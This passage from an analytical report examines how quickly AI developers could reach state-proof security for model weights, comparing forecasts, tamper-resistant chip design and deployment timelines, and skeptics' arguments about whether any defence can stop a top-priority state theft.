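*Security Forecast* (Dean, April 2025) predicts much faster progress. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. In the forecast, China steals the leading American company's model weights early in 2027. Governments then make security a top priority, and both countries go from level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months. China reaches level 5 in late 2027, a few months before the United States, because it has gathered its AI work in one place and fears sabotage more.

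Dean does not mention a new accelerator, and twelve months is too short to design and manufacture one at today's pace. The forecast relies on government help, isolated networks, strict limits on who knows what, and AI systems with superhuman hacking skills. In effect, Dean predicts that an AI project can be secure against state attackers without tamper-resistant chips, while RAND and the SL5 Task Force both think such chips are necessary.

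Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Dean counts a project as level 5 if it has a 95% chance of defeating a top-priority attempt to steal the weights in under two months. A bandwidth cap makes that standard much easier to meet. At about 390 kilobytes per second, copying out a two-terabyte model takes about 60 days (2,000,000,000 ÷ 390 ≈ 5.1 million seconds). RAND's definition assumes attackers who can spend years on one operation, which gives them far longer to copy the file.

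Dean drew partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops. Respondents strongly expected a state to steal a frontier US model before 2030, and largely agreed that SL5 would require government help and more than six months of work. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most, so the polls show what specialists believe but are weak evidence of whether 12 months is enough.

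### Estimates for the hardware alone

Research on governance chips is more relevant to accelerators. These chips could provide proof of how someone is using them, or block use without a license. They need tamper resistance because their owners might want to defeat these controls, so their designers face much the same physical problem as a developer protecting weights on someone else's premises.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would probably take one to three years. It estimates two to five years for making new chips with stronger security, including the time for them to replace most of the chips in use. Adding a secure processor avoids designing a new accelerator, and the added processor can be much slower than the main chip. Being able to use a slower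 processor helps less with protecting weights, since the accelerator itself has to handle them at full speed.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a longer timeline, with 1.5 to 4 years of research and development followed by four years of deployment before enough chips have the feature. These figures come from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues. Aarne also co-wrote the estimate that protected chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones, so the two long ranges are not independent.

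All of these ranges start when somebody begins the work. The table counts from the date of publication, which is the most favorable assumption.

| Published date or range | Made in | Kind | Earliest and latest date it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's five years | Mid-2024 | Rough estimate for a whole program | Mid-2029 |
| Level 5 in the *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | Prediction, with no new chip | Late 2027 in China, a few months later in the US |
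| SL5 Task Force, first goal | May 2025 | Goal | May 2028 |
| National sprint | 2025 | Plan that needs government action | 2027 to 2028 |
| Enclosures around existing chips | June 2025 | Estimate of duration | Mid-2026 to mid-2028 |
| New secure chips, including replacement of old ones | June 2025 | Estimate of duration | Mid-2027 to mid-2030 |
| SL5 Task Force, current goal | March 2026 | Goal | 2028 to 2029 |
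| Governance features in widespread use | April 2026 | Estimate of duration | Late 2031 to spring 2034 |

### Counting back from the end of 2028

The measured lead times of real products offer a check on the SL5 Task Force's earlier year. Suppose that a customer should be able to rent a tamper-resistant accelerator by 31 December 2028. The latest date for specifying the feature is then:

specification date = 31 December 2028 − release lag − manufacturing time − design time

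Design, from concept to tapeout, usually takes two to three years. Manufacturing, from tapeout to the first customers, took about ten months for Nvidia's Rubin. The release lag, from the first shipments to a finished cloud service, was 23 months for the H100 on Azure.

If the lag matches the H100's, the chips would have to start shipping by the end of January 2027, about eight weeks from now. Tapeout would have been due ten months before that, at the end of March 2026, the month the SL5 Task Force published its draft. A two-year design would have needed the feature in its plan by March 2024, shortly before either RAND or OpenAI had published what they wanted from accelerators, and a three-year design would have needed it by March 2023.

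Later generations may have shorter delays. The gap between Nvidia's announcement and its production software was at least eight months shorter for Blackwell than for the H100. If the wait between shipment and cloud release also shrank by eight months, it would be 15 months.

| Release lag | First shipments | Tapeout | Specified by, three-year design | Specified by, two-year design | Specified by, nine-month design |
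|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 months | January 2027 | March 2026 | March 2023 | March 2024 | June 2025 |
| 15 months | September 2027 | November 2026 | November 2023 | November 2024 | February 2026 |
| None | December 2028 | February 2028 | February 2025 | February 2026 | May 2027 |

The bottom row assumes that a cloud company offers the finished service on the day the first chips ship, which has never happened with a confidential GPU. Even then, a two-year design would have had to include the feature a month before the SL5 draft came out. On these assumptions, an accelerator can meet the 2028 date only if a chipmaker had already decided to include tamper protection or somebody designs a chip much faster than usual.

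### The assumptions that move the answer

The specification date depends most on design time. Shortening the design from three years to nine months moves the date by 27 months, slightly more than removing a release lag as long as the H100's would.

The nine months come from OpenAI's account of its Jalapeño chip, and OpenAI partly credits its own models for the speed. The change has been quick, since the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) was still recommending a large initiative to cut the time and cost of custom chip design with AI. A team that started in January 2027 would have 24 months until the end of 2028. Manufacturing and testing would take ten, so a nine-month design would leave five for the cloud release, which would be enough only if almost nothing went wrong. Counted from the first hires, Jalapeño took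 about 16 months to reach tapeout. At that speed, the team would miss the end of 2028 but could meet the end of 2029, with ten months for the release.

AI design tools help least with the tamper-resistant package, which is the new part of these accelerators. The tools write and check circuits, but engineers have to build samples of the package, ship them, heat them and attack them to learn whether the design works. Each failed sample adds weeks or months that software can't remove. Ten months from tapeout to customers may therefore be optimistic for a first attempt, particularly since Google's OpenTitan chip took 28 months to get from tapeout into a Chromebook.

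Two of the assumptions may be too strict. A feature can sometimes enter a design late, as the H100's confidential mode did, because Nvidia already had most of the parts. No one has such parts for a shielded accelerator package, unless the government licenses some. The assumed release lag may also be too long, because a new chip could reuse much of the H100's software and attestation work. But the H100 took 23 months to reach only a single-GPU service, and a frontier model needs more than one GPU.

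An enclosure around existing servers is the least demanding option for 2028. If a company began in January 2027 and took the one to three years that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates, it would finish between January 2028 and January 2030. The enclosure would keep out probes like the one in TEE.fail, but it would not make the accelerator independent of the CPU or prevent a composition attack. It would therefore meet only part of what the SL5 Task Force asks for.

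### Whether anything can be state-proof

Some security practitioners think all of these dates are irrelevant, including the experts who told RAND that no defense could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's own benchmark for the top security level is only that a system "could plausibly" stop most such operations.

Their first argument is that the attacker has many ways in. RAND's definition gives the attacker about 1,000 experts, years of time, up to $1 billion and access to infrastructure the state has built over decades. A developer that uses its weights every day has to keep them readable somewhere, maintain the machines around them, employ people who can reach them and buy parts from factories it doesn't control. Even if a perfect chip closed one route, the attacker could still coerce an engineer, alter a component before delivery or use an unknown flaw in the software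 that feeds the chip.

They also argue that companies will never adopt measures strong enough to matter, because isolated networks and a fully vetted supply chain would slow them down too much. Instead, they expect a company that says it wants state-proof security to install something weaker and call it equivalent. Some evidence supports this. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, although by October it had built prototypes. Thiergart, who wants SL5 to succeed, has asked whether a developer could keep serving a model at that level.

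The skeptics' claim is hard to test, because a state has reason to keep quiet whether it steals a model or fails to. Even if they are right, the hardware can still be useful if it makes theft more expensive, so developers should ask how much a theft would cost. Dean gives a budget of up to $10 million for a state agency's standard operations and up to $1 billion for a top-priority one. A protection that only a top-priority operation could defeat therefore makes the theft about 100 times as expensive, and a state that can mount only a few such operations has to give up another one to steal the model. Thiergart similarly argues that even an incomplete effort could make attacks "a lot more expensive".

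Tamper resistance looks more useful by that measure than as a promise of safety. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000. If the same secrets were available only inside a shielded package, the attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory, skilled staff and several accelerators to destroy while learning to open one. A developer could write a minimum attack cost into a purchase contract by hiring a laboratory, giving it a fixed budget and a number of sample chips, and accepting the design only if the laboratory failed to extract a key.

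Attack costs can fall again, however, if all chips of one design share a weakness, because the expense of finding it is spread over every later theft. AI also makes some attacks cheaper. Thiergart noted that by May 2025 someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. AI helps software attacks more than physical ones, which still require someone to open the chip's package.

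### What events have tested by December 2026

Half of RAND's five years has passed. Of the three kinds of measure it listed, none is finished:

- Anthropic limits bandwidth with network-level restrictions, while RAND wanted physical limits.
- Isolated environments exist at Anthropic as prototypes.
- No accelerator on sale protects its weights the way a hardware security module protects a key.

Work on all three could still finish by mid-2029, but the hardware has the furthest to go.

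RAND also made a short-term judgment that has partly held up. It listed confidential computing among its urgent priorities and thought most of them feasible within about a year, but warned that confidential computing was harder. Azure's single-GPU service opened about four months after the report. Encrypted eight-GPU servers, which a large model needs, reached customers in March 2026, nearly two years after the report.

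Dean expected leading US companies to remain at level 2 until 2026 and then to restrict the connections leaving their data centers. Anthropic announced its first bandwidth limits earlier than that, in May 2025, a month after the forecast. Level 3 also requires protection against insiders, which is running late. In August 2026 Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders. Outsiders can't measure whether a company has a 95% chance of defeating an attack, so nobody can say exactly which level a company has reached.

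The estimates that an enclosure would take one to three years can't be proved wrong until someone starts building one, and no chipmaker has announced a tamper-proof enclosure for its accelerators. Thiergart hoped the SL5 work would take one to two years. It wasn't finished by May 2026, the end of the first year. The second year ends in May 2027, a few months after the theft in Dean's scenario.
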